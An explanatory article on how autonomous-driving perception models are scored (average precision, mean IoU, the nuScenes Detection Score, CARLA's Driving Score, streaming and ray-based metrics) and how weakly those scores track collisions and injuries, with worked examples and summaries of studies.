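# Perception Benchmark Scores and Real-World Harm in Driving Systems

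## How driving perception is built, scored and tested

Driving perception is the part of an automated driving system that uses sensor readings to identify and locate what is around the vehicle. Robotaxis depend on it entirely, and driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking depend on simpler forms of it. Researchers compare perception models by running them on recorded drives in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and cyclists, then scoring how closely each model's output matches those marks. The two most common scores are mean average precision (mAP), for models that draw boxes around objects, and mean intersection over union (mIoU), for models that label every pixel.

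Both scores count errors in boxes or pixels. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) starts from the premise that a detector with higher accuracy and precision on a dataset need not lead to safer driving. By contrast, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a list of evaluation tools kept by an intergovernmental organisation, one of the main detection scores directly supports safety because it measures how well a system detects objects. Whether a better score means safer driving depends largely on what the rest of the driving system does with each detection.

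### From sensors to steering

Most autonomous vehicles carry cameras together with sensors that measure distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a driving dataset of the same name, compares these sensors. Cameras capture colour, edges and lighting, but judging distance from an image is hard. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, locates surfaces very accurately, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures an object's speed from the Doppler shift, but it returns even fewer points than lidar and locates them less precisely.

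In a modular system, the readings then pass through a chain of separate programs. An object detector turns them into a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image or every cell of a map seen from above. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next, and a prediction module estimates where each object will go. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, the researchers' term for the vehicle whose system they are evaluating. Finally, a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

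Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built such a chain in a simulator, with a tracker, a planner and a controller between the detector and the steering. The tracker matches each newly detected box to an earlier one and estimates speed by dividing the distance between the last two box centres by the time between them. The planner receives only objects that the tracker has followed for four consecutive frames. It returns a set of waypoints, and the controller steers towards them.

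Each of these choices changes how much a detection error matters. The four-frame rule filters out a phantom car that appears for a single frame, but it also delays the detection of a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The speed rule magnifies small position errors. At ten frames a second, a box centre that shifts by 20 centimetres between frames can make a parked car appear to move at 2 metres per second.

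End-to-end models replace the chain with one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a planned path. Many still produce boxes or maps as intermediate outputs.

### Average precision by hand

To score a detector, an evaluator first decides which of its predicted boxes are right. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A predicted box counts as a true positive if its IoU with a true object of the same class clears a set threshold. A box with no such match is a false positive, as is a second box on an object that is already matched. A true object with no matching box is a false negative.

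Two ratios follow from the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Both depend on the minimum confidence a box needs to count. Raising this cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a single cut-off by going through all the boxes in order of confidence, highest first.

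Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes.

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

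AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, wrote the common form of it, apart from a factor of 100, as

AP = ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. In words: at each level of recall, take the best precision available at that level or any higher one. For recall up to 0.50 that is 1.00. Between 0.50 and 0.75 it is 0.75. Beyond 0.75 it is zero, since the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875.

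AP depends on the order of the boxes. If the detector had given the real car a higher confidence score than the phantom, the third and fourth boxes would trade places and AP would rise to 0.75. Deleting the fifth box would leave AP at 0.6875.

Benchmarks rank boxes pooled from thousands of frames, but the arithmetic is the same. Mean average precision averages AP over the object classes, so cars, pedestrians and traffic cones carry equal weight no matter how many of each appear in the data.

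### Mean IoU

Segmentation models produce no ranked list, so evaluators score the labels directly. For each class c they count pixels over the whole dataset and compute

IoU(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FP(c) + FN(c))

mIoU = the sum of IoU(c) over all classes, divided by the number of classes

If 100 pixels belong to the pedestrian class and a model labels 90 pixels as pedestrian, 80 of them correctly, it has 80 true positives, 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, for an IoU of 80/110, or 0.73. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (Barbosa and Osório, 2023) lists mean IoU (mIoU) as the segmentation measure for BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and A2D2, among other driving datasets.

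### Three datasets and what they rank by

KITTI, recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe and published in 2012, is the oldest of the three datasets that matter most for detection. Its object benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's page on the cvlibs site, requires a detected box to overlap the labelled box by at least 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. KITTI ranks every method on objects of moderate difficulty, which must be at least 25 pixels tall and at most partly hidden.

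KITTI ranks methods by AP and average orientation similarity (AOS), a variant of AP that gives each correct box more credit the closer its heading is to the true one. Since October 2019 the organisers have sampled the precision-recall curve at 40 recall positions instead of 11. For the worked example above, the old rule would give 0.682 and the new one 0.6875, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. On the car leaderboard the leading method scores 98.06% and the hundredth 94.77%, which leaves little room for improvement.

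Sun and colleagues described the Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, as 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with about 12 million labelled boxes in the lidar data alone. Because AP ignores heading, which tracking and behaviour prediction both need, they proposed mean average precision with heading (mAPH), which weights each true positive from one for a perfect heading down to zero for a reversed one. Waymo's main leaderboard, *3d detection*, ranks models by mAPH over vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at difficulty Level 2, which includes both easy and hard objects. Camera-only models have a separate leaderboard with its own measure. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo held no formal contests in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open.

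nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. People labelled 1.4 million boxes in it, and a typical labelled frame has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. Its detection benchmark covers ten classes and departs from the other two in how it decides that a box is right. It ignores overlap and asks whether the centre of the predicted box lies close enough to the centre of the true one, measured on the ground.

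The reason is that people are small. If a detector places everything 60 centimetres too far to the left, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from above and facing forward, still overlaps its true box with an IoU of 0.5, but a pedestrian 60 centimetres across has an IoU of zero. Caesar and colleagues found that under KITTI's overlap rule, the published methods they compared all scored zero AP on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked. Centre distance treats the two errors alike. It also let them compare camera models, which tend to misjudge distance, with lidar models on the same list, and on bicycles the order of the two kinds flipped.

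nuScenes computes AP at four distance thresholds (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages over thresholds and classes to get mAP. A match at 4 metres is generous, so the benchmark also measures how good the matched boxes are. It takes five errors: position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for example). The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines them:

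NDS = (1/10) × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)) ]

The sum runs over the five errors, each averaged over classes. Half the weight therefore goes to finding objects and half to describing them. Two detectors from the original paper show how the second half affects the score.

| Measure | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error (m) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
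| Size error (1 − IoU once aligned) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error (radians) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error (1 − accuracy) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

The two models are level on mAP, but the lidar model is well ahead on NDS, mainly because the camera model gets no credit for velocity. The formula caps each error at 1, so an average velocity error of 1.55 metres per second scores the same as one of 15. The benchmark's designers based the weights on their own judgement of what matters, not on crash data. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses the same matching rule and formula.

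### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Everything so far scores perception alone. To score driving, researchers have two kinds of test.

An open-loop test replays recorded data. The system proposes a path, but the recording plays on unchanged, so other road users never brake or swerve in response. Researchers usually measure the distance between the proposed path and the human driver's path, averaged over the next one to three seconds. They also report an open-loop collision rate, which they compute by placing a box the size of the ego vehicle at each proposed waypoint and checking whether it overlaps any recorded object.

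*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can score well on an open-loop test without camera or lidar data. The model's input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and a command to turn or go straight. Its average distance from the human path was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for the best of the models that used cameras or lidar. Its collision rate was higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819. Most of nuScenes is gentle driving in a nearly straight line, and a car's last two seconds predict its next three fairly well. Zhai and colleagues called their own model an impractical toy. They also found that the checking software registered collisions on about 2% of the human driver's actual paths, although none had happened, because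 it rounded positions to half-metre squares.

In a closed-loop test the system really drives, on a road or in a simulator, and its choices change what it meets next. If it brakes late, the gap closes. The simulator in most of the research is CARLA, an open platform with towns, traffic and weather, and the usual outcomes are a count of collisions and the CARLA Driving Score. For each route the score is

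Driving Score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty

and the system's overall result is the average over routes. The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60 and each red light by 0.70. Multiplication had an odd consequence. A system that hit one vehicle in every quarter of a route would score 18 if it gave up halfway and 13 if it finished.

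Competitors noticed, and some built systems that looked for the best moment to stop. In March 2025 the maintainers of CARLA changed the penalty and advised against comparing new scores with those from the version just before. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the penalty is

1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

with coefficients of 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. The same clumsy system now scores 21 at the halfway point and 26 at the end, so finishing pays.

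Both versions combine safety with route completion. In either one, a system that hits one pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, the same as a system that drives half the route without fault and then stops. Schreier and colleagues therefore reported the collision count separately, since it does not factor in route completion. However, the count can be low simply because the system hardly moves.

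### From a score to an injury

Linking a perception benchmark score to real-world harm involves measuring four different things, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next.

The next measure after the perception score is whether the planner chooses a different path when given the detector's boxes than it would if given the true objects. Philion and colleagues contrasted missing a parked car far down the road with missing a car braking hard just in front. Standard metrics penalize both misses equally, but only the second is likely to change what a sensible planner does. Similarly, a false detection in the lane ahead can make the vehicle brake for no reason, while one in a distant parking space has no effect on the plan.

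Simulated collisions are the third thing to measure. A changed plan may not lead to one, because the detector may recover a few frames later, the gap may be long enough, or another driver may give way. A collision can also happen with perfect perception if the planner chooses badly.

The fourth is an injury on the road. It depends on impact speed, who was struck and how well the simulator resembled the street. The CARLA coefficients vary with what the vehicle hits but not with its speed, so a collision at walking pace counts the same as one at full speed.

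Most of the evidence comes from offline tests because simulation and road tests take much longer. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores and three days to run it through their 36 simulated routes on one graphics card. On real roads, as Philion and colleagues pointed out, a better system must drive more miles before it has produced enough failures to measure, and no two drives present the same situation.

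## What average precision and mean IoU leave out

The usual complaint about offline scores is that they count errors without weighing them. Written out, the complaint is a short argument:

1. Perception errors differ in consequence. A few can cause a crash, and most change nothing.
2. Average precision and mean IoU give an error the same weight whatever its consequence.
3. So a model can have the higher score and still make the more dangerous errors.

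The first premise has decent evidence behind it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Those thresholds are a matter of judgement, but even the low end of that range means most errors were harmless.

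Mean average precision (mAP) averages over classes, so cars do not outweigh pedestrians just because they are more common. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) also penalizes errors in speed and heading. But neither score adjusts the penalty for an error according to where the object is or where the ego vehicle is going.

The argument shows that a score that ignores consequences can misrank detectors, but not how often this happens. If exactly one in ten of every detector's errors were dangerous, counting all errors would rank detectors in the same order as counting only the dangerous ones. Misranking becomes common only if the dangerous share varies enough between detectors to outweigh the differences in their total errors. There is some reason to doubt that it varies this much. Near objects cover more pixels and return more laser points than far ones, so a detector that finds distant cars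 will usually find near ones too. Finding out how often exceptions occur would require driving tests of many detectors.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for real-world perception tests. One of the unanswered questions it listed was when a vehicle perceives its surroundings "well enough".

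### Ninety cars against eighty

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 cars, one of which is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane 15 metres ahead, and neither detector produces false positives. Detector A finds 90 of the cars but misses the one ahead. Detector B finds 80, including the one ahead, and misses only distant parked cars. Precision is 1 at every recall level either detector reaches, so AP equals recall, which is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B.

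The ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The braking it needs to stop in time is

deceleration = v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, d is the gap and t is the delay before the brakes act. With no delay at all, that is 225/30, or 7.5 m/s², which is already violent. With the 0.3 seconds that Kaul and colleagues allow between sensor and brake, it is 10.7 m/s². They treat 10 as the most a car can manage. So if detector A first reports the car at 15 metres, the ego vehicle hits it. If detector B has been reporting the car since it was 50 metres away, 2.5 m/s² would have been enough.

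The example depends on A making the worst possible miss. If each detector's misses fell at random, A would miss the car ahead 10% of the time and B 20% of the time, so A would be safer as well as higher-scoring. B is safer in the example only because its misses are concentrated where they do no harm. To judge a real detector's safety, one would therefore want to know where its misses are concentrated, which AP does not measure.

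### Where the object is and how it moves

The most obvious omission is the object's position relative to the ego vehicle's path, which distinguishes Philion and colleagues' distant parked car from their car braking just in front. Weighting by distance would help only roughly, because an oncoming car 10 metres away in its own lane usually passes without incident, while a cyclist 40 metres away may be about to turn across the road. The risk depends on whether the two paths will meet. Judging that requires predicting how both road users will move, and a benchmark that compares boxes frame by frame includes no such prediction.

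Closing speed matters as much as distance. If the car in the worked example were moving at 10 m/s and everything else stayed the same, the gap would close at 5 m/s and the required braking would fall from 10.7 to 0.9 m/s². Kaul and colleagues describe a real case from Argoverse 2, in which the detector BEVFusion failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle almost directly in front of the ego vehicle. Because the gap was closing slowly, the braking needed never rose above 2.4 m/s², and it fell to zero as both vehicles came to a stop.

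*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, argues that measures such as IoU leave out object types and velocities. This criticism applies only partly to NDS, which includes velocity error for matched boxes but does not account for the speed of missed cars.

Average precision and mean IoU also leave out the direction of a position error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck ahead of the ego vehicle and two wrong boxes, one too far away and one too near. Both boxes have the same IoU and are off by the same distance, but the far one leaves the back of the truck uncovered.

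In the worked example, suppose the car is 4.5 metres long, its rear bumper is 15 metres away, and the predicted box is off by 1 metre. The predicted and true boxes overlap by 3.5 metres out of a combined 5.5, so the IoU is 0.64 whether the predicted box is too far away or too near. If it is too far away, a planner designed to stop just at the bumper calculates a stopping distance of 16 metres, brakes at 7.0 m/s², and hits the real car at 3.75 m/s (13.5 km/h). If it is too near, the planner brakes at 8.0 m/s² and stops a metre short. Later frames would normally correct the estimate as the gap closes, unless the error persists.

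The scores also don't measure how long an error lasts, because benchmarks pool results from all frames. Two detectors that each miss 10% of the labelled cars across all frames have the same recall. One might miss each car in one frame out of ten, and a tracker can bridge gaps like that. The other might never detect a tenth of the cars.

The same is true of false positives. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds, or 39 labelled frames, some 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. Braking for it would have been mild in any one frame, at most 1.6 m/s², but over the whole episode it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, nearly all its speed. Thirty-nine one-frame phantoms of the same confidence, scattered through the dataset, would lower AP by the same amount, but Schreier and colleagues' four-frame rule would filter out all of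 them.

### Answers that arrive late

A camera frame is out of date by the time the detector finishes processing it. Standard benchmarks don't measure the effect of this delay, because they compare each output with the frame it came from, however long the computation took. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 10.5 metres while a detector spends 700 milliseconds on one image.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, designed a test that charges for the delay. Video arrives at 30 frames a second. Each time a frame arrives, the test takes whatever output the detector finished last and scores it against the true boxes for the new frame. If yᵢ is the truth at time tᵢ, and the detector finishes its output ŷⱼ at time sⱼ, then the test pairs

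yᵢ with ŷⱼ, where j is the most recent output with sⱼ < tᵢ

and computes the usual score over all the pairs. Any single-frame score will do. Li and colleagues mainly used AP for boxes drawn on the image, with 24 validation videos of city driving and a single graphics card.

| Set-up | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, delay ignored | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
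| Fast detector on a much smaller image, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mid-speed detector on a half-size image, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, choosing which frames to process | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, also forecasting each box's position | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, on a larger image | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector loses five sixths of its score. The fast one keeps up with the video but misses too much, because it has to work on an image shrunk to a fifth of its original width and height. A detector between the two in speed and accuracy does best. Choosing which frames to process also helps, because waiting a few milliseconds for the next frame can be better than starting on one that is about to go stale. Forecasting helps more, by linking boxes across frames, estimating their motion and moving each one to where the object should be by now. Even with unlimited graphics cards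 in simulation, AP reached only 20.3.

These figures depend on the hardware, and the 2020 experiment used a graphics card that was already old, so they exaggerate the problem for a modern vehicle. The more lasting result is that the detector with the highest offline score is not the one to run on a moving car. But streaming AP still counts every object equally, as ordinary AP does, and it depends on how far boxes have shifted in the image. A car ahead that keeps pace with the ego vehicle hardly shifts, while parked cars at the roadside move quickly across the frame, so some of the lost score probably comes from objects that pose no threat.

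Most later work has tried to improve scores on this test. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) focuses on detectors that finish within one frame, which simplifies the task to predicting the boxes for the next frame. *DaDe* (2022) points out that such a detector may run late on a busy onboard computer, and because it can only predict the next frame, its boxes are then out of date. *MTD* (2023) therefore estimates the current delay and picks among several future time steps, and it separately measures whether it picked the right one.

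The best trade-off between speed and accuracy also changes with the surroundings, according to *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022). The paper extends the idea from detection to tracking, and its method adjusts the trade-off as the vehicle drives.

### What one pedestrian costs in mIoU

Mean IoU has all the omissions described so far, and because it counts pixels, it also doesn't account for which pixels belong to the same object.

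Take a dataset with 19 classes and a million pixels of people, and a model that labels the person class perfectly except for one pedestrian, whom it labels as road. The pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels, a figure roughly 100 pixels tall and 40 wide. The IoU for the person class is then

996,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.996

That is a loss of 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.02 points when averaged over 19 classes. The 4,000 pixels also count as false positives for road, but road covers so much of a typical street scene that the effect is negligible.

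If the million pixels belonged to 250 pedestrians of this size, trimming 16 pixels from the outline of each would lower mIoU as much as missing one pedestrian entirely, though the trimming would make no difference to a planner. Because mIoU averages over classes, it still penalizes a missing pedestrian far more than plain pixel accuracy, which is the share of all pixels labelled correctly.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, observe that five wrong pixels scattered over an image matter less than five in a clump, and least of all if they are away from the vehicle's path. Their check first discards errors outside a critical region at the bottom centre of the image. It then ignores errors along the border between two objects, on the assumption that the planner keeps a safety margin. Finally, it slides a square window over what remains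 and returns "unsafe" if at least half the pixels in any window are wrong.

The smallest window they used was 20 pixels across. With the camera in their worked calculation, one pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so the window corresponds to an object about 19 centimetres wide. Larger windows need checking too, because the share of wrong pixels can be low at one window size and much higher at the next. For example, if only the four corner pixels of a three-by-three square are wrong, every two-by-two window inside it is 25% warong, but the whole square is 44% wrong.

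Cheng and colleagues showed the result on two street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. In one, the model labelled 86% of pixels correctly but the check returned "unsafe", which means only that the image failed the check. In the other, the model labelled 84% correctly and the image passed. The demonstration covers only two images and uses pixel accuracy, not mIoU, but it shows how a more accurate output can fail the check while a less accurate one passes. The check treats all classes alike, so a truck labelled as a bus would fail just as a truck labelled as road would.

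Another group went after exactly that difference. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, a dataset of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light, proposed Safe mIoU. They arrange the 30 classes in a tree with four levels, so that similar classes sit close together. For an important class c, such as a person or a vehicle, the score is

safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ (tree distance from c to s / 4) × (share of c's pixels mislabelled as s)

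where the share has the same denominator as the IoU. Truck and bus are at distance 1, sidewalk and motorcycle at distance 3. A class can go below zero, and in practice bicycles do.

Safe mIoU changes the penalty for confusing one class with another, but small objects still have little effect on the score. If road is at distance 3 from person, the missing pedestrian lowers the person class's score by 0.4 × 1.75, or 0.7 points. The average over 19 classes then falls by only 0.037 points, compared with 0.021 under standard mIoU.

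*ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often mIoU and Safe mIoU disagree. The organisers ranked entries on the IDD-AW images by Safe mIoU. The entry with the best mIoU, 68.54, came second, behind one with an mIoU of 68.32. Across the eight entries in the results table, including two baselines, the two rankings differ only by three swaps between neighbours, so 25 of the 28 possible pairs come out in the same order. This suggests that the measures are correlated, although the organisers concluded that they are "not directly correlated". Some of the agreement is built in, since Safe mIoU is mIoU minus a penalty, but the results are what one would expect if mIoU does misrank entries, mostly when their scores are close.

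### Thick walls and RayIoU

In the cases so far, the score leaves out something that matters. With 3D occupancy models, researchers found that a model could raise its mIoU by getting the scene wrong.

An occupancy model divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts what fills each one. The usual benchmark, Occ3D-nuScenes, uses 640,000 voxels, each 40 centimetres across, and scores models by mIoU over 17 classes. The true labels come from lidar, which cannot penetrate solid surfaces, so the space behind a surface is often labelled empty when its contents are unknown. To avoid penalizing good guesses about that space, the benchmark scores only the voxels currently visible to the cameras.

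Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction*, noticed what this does to training. If a model also learns only from the visible voxels, nothing corrects it for filling the space behind a surface, so it predicts surfaces that are far too thick. The scoring then favours it. Suppose that a wall is one voxel deep and the model predicts a thick block:

- If the front of the block is one voxel too near, the score covers one wrong voxel and one right one, and IoU is 1/2.
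- If it is two voxels too near, IoU is 1/3.
- If it is one voxel too far, the only scored voxel is wrong, and IoU is 0.

Under mean IoU, a model that predicts thick surfaces can score well by guessing that a surface is near, while a model that predicts a thin wall scores zero if the wall is one voxel off in either direction.

When Liu and colleagues trained BEVFormer, a camera-based model, only on visible voxels, its mIoU rose from 23.7 to 39.2. To check whether the predicted scene had improved, they devised RayIoU, which simulates lidar. It sends out rays from points along the vehicle's route and finds the first filled voxel each ray meets, ignoring anything behind it. A ray counts as correct if that voxel has the right class and its distance is within a threshold of the true one. RayIoU averages the results for thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 metres. Training only on visible voxels lowered BEVFormer's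 RayIoU by about one point. A second model, FB-Occ, gained 11 points of mIoU from the same change but lost 2 points of RayIoU.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. Liu and colleagues' own model, SparseOcc, has an mIoU of about 30, compared with 39 for FB-Occ, but even its basic version has a higher RayIoU, at 34.0 to 33.5. Readers might be wary of this result because the same paper introduced both RayIoU and SparseOcc, but others have since used the metric. *OPUS* (2024) repeats the warning that overestimation can inflate mIoU and reports both scores, and *Let Occ Flow* (2024) uses RayIoU because methods like its own tend to produce thick surfaces.

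Part of the 15-point gain was real. Training on visible voxels improved RayIoU for most foreground objects, including buses, bicycles and trucks. The losses came from road, pavement and open ground, which the models predicted too high and too thick. Buses and bicycles may well matter more for avoiding collisions. RayIoU also scores a surface 1.9 metres too far away the same as one 1.9 metres too near, so the problem with the truck remains. Liu and colleagues did not run a planner on either version, so it is unknown which would drive better.

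### Few comparisons with driving

Few studies compare segmentation or occupancy mIoU with planning results, even in 2025 and 2026. Most existing comparisons appear incidentally in papers about new models.

Those papers generally report that mIoU and planning improve together. *GEM* (2026) represents a scene as a collection of soft 3D blobs. Halving the number of blobs from 25,600 to 12,800 barely changed mIoU or planning, and halving it again made both worse. *OccWAM* (2026) reports the best average mIoU and the best open-loop planning in the same model. Neither result shows that higher mIoU caused the better planning, because a stronger network may be better at both.

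*Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real test by giving different occupancy predictions to the same planner, which had been trained on true occupancy. The study replayed nuScenes drives and measured how far the planner's path was from the human driver's and how often it led to a collision.

| Input to the planner | Average distance from human path | Collision rate |
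|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer's occupancy | 3.31 m | 3.50% |
| Their own model's occupancy | 3.01 m | 3.34% |
| True occupancy | 2.95 m | 3.76% |

Their model's mIoU was 7 points above BEVFormer's, and it planned slightly better on both measures. But planning from the true occupancy produced more collisions than planning from either model's prediction, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in this test are weak evidence of better planning. The planner was also poor. Its paths strayed about 3 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.29 metres for Zhai and colleagues' model without any sensors on the same dataset.

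Voxel scores are likely to be an imperfect guide to planning quality, and not only in driving. *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (2026), which concerns robots that map buildings and other spaces, describes a planner that uses predicted occupancy both to judge how useful a path is and to check that it is clear. One wrong voxel can rule out a good path. The path also determines what the robot sees next, so accuracy at a single step cannot fully capture the effect of an error.

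*Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto, 2026) is the one closed-loop comparison. It tested models that turn camera images into a top-down map of the road, the planned route and the lane boundaries. A driving program trained on perfect maps then steered by the predicted ones in CARLA. The program stayed the same throughout, so any difference in driving came from the maps. It drove only five episodes per model in each of two towns, with no other traffic, and each episode ended at the first infraction.

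| Map model | Mean IoU, Town01 | Distance driven | Mean IoU, Town02 | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier three-layer model | 0.764 | 159 m | 0.679 | 27 m |
| Six-layer model, weighted training | 0.713 | 261 m | 0.636 | 106 m |
| Six-layer model, ordinary training | 0.685 | 151 m | 0.635 | 52 m |
| Perfect maps | – | 598 m | – | 604 m |

The model with the highest mean IoU drove second best of the three in Town01 and worst in Town02, so mean IoU did not rank the models by how well they drove. Each model drove only five episodes per town, though, so small gaps between them mean little. The model that drove best was the only one to finish an episode on predicted maps, and it finished just one of ten.

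Dos Santos and colleagues give the same explanation as in the worked detection example, with stretches of road in place of cars. Most of a route is straight, so straight road dominates the average, but the vehicles failed at bends and junctions. Their weighted training gave extra importance to moments of unusual steering or throttle, which mostly occur at bends and junctions. Even so, the best driver failed to make one left turn in Town02, where its map of the planned route had an IoU of only 0.156.

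## Scores based on distance, coverage and braking

A task-aware metric is a perception score that weights errors by their expected effect on driving. Researchers can compute many of these metrics without a planner, on any dataset with labelled objects, because they use only the positions of the bounding boxes and sometimes speeds and simple assumptions about braking. They range from simple metrics that use only the distance to each object to more elaborate ones that estimate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake because of an error.

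### Making near objects count for more

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, work from Waymo and Google, change how average precision (AP) counts objects. An object at distance d from the ego vehicle counts as 1/d^β instead of 1:

weighted precision = Σ 1/d^β over true positives / Σ 1/d^β over all predicted boxes

weighted recall = Σ 1/d^β over true positives / Σ 1/d^β over all real objects

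AP is still the area under the precision-recall curve. Deng and colleagues set β to 3, so one car at 10 metres counts as much as 125 cars at 50 metres.

This can reverse the result of the earlier example, in which detector A found 90 of 100 cars but missed the one stopped 15 metres ahead, while detector B found 80, including that one. If the other 99 cars are all 60 metres away, the scores depend on β as follows.

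| β | Weight of the near car relative to a far one | AP of detector A | AP of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary AP) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

So which detector scores higher depends on the exponent, and physics offers little basis for choosing one. For a given closing speed, the braking needed to stop is roughly proportional to 1/d, which would suggest an exponent of 1. Detector A still leads at that value.

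### Errors in the gap

Deng and colleagues combine this weighting with a different test of whether a box is right. Their Support Distance Error (SDE) measures how far the detector misjudges the gaps that a planner needs. There are two such gaps. The longitudinal distance is how far ahead the nearest part of the object is, and the lateral distance is how far its nearest part lies to the side of the ego vehicle's line of travel. For each one,

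error = true distance − predicted distance

and SDE is the larger of the two errors, ignoring sign. A box counts as a true positive if its SDE is below 20 centimetres.

The true distances come from lidar points collected on the object's surface over many frames, not from the labelled box. Because a box doesn't follow a car's rounded corners, even hand-drawn boxes have an average SDE of 6 centimetres for objects within 5 metres.

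To compare SDE with intersection over union (IoU), Deng and colleagues enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and looked for near passes, in which an object overlapped the enlarged outline. The mean IoU of the boxes was 0.903 when the lidar points and the detector PV-RCNN both showed an overlap, and 0.904 when only one of them did. The mean SDE was 11 centimetres in the first case and 16 in the second. Unlike IoU, SDE therefore gave some indication of whether the detector had judged a near pass correctly.

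Ranking the four tested detectors by the combined score instead of IoU-based AP swapped only the bottom two. PointPillars, a fast and simple lidar detector, had a combined score of 0.817 to PV-RCNN's 0.808, although its AP was well below, at 0.720 to 0.797.

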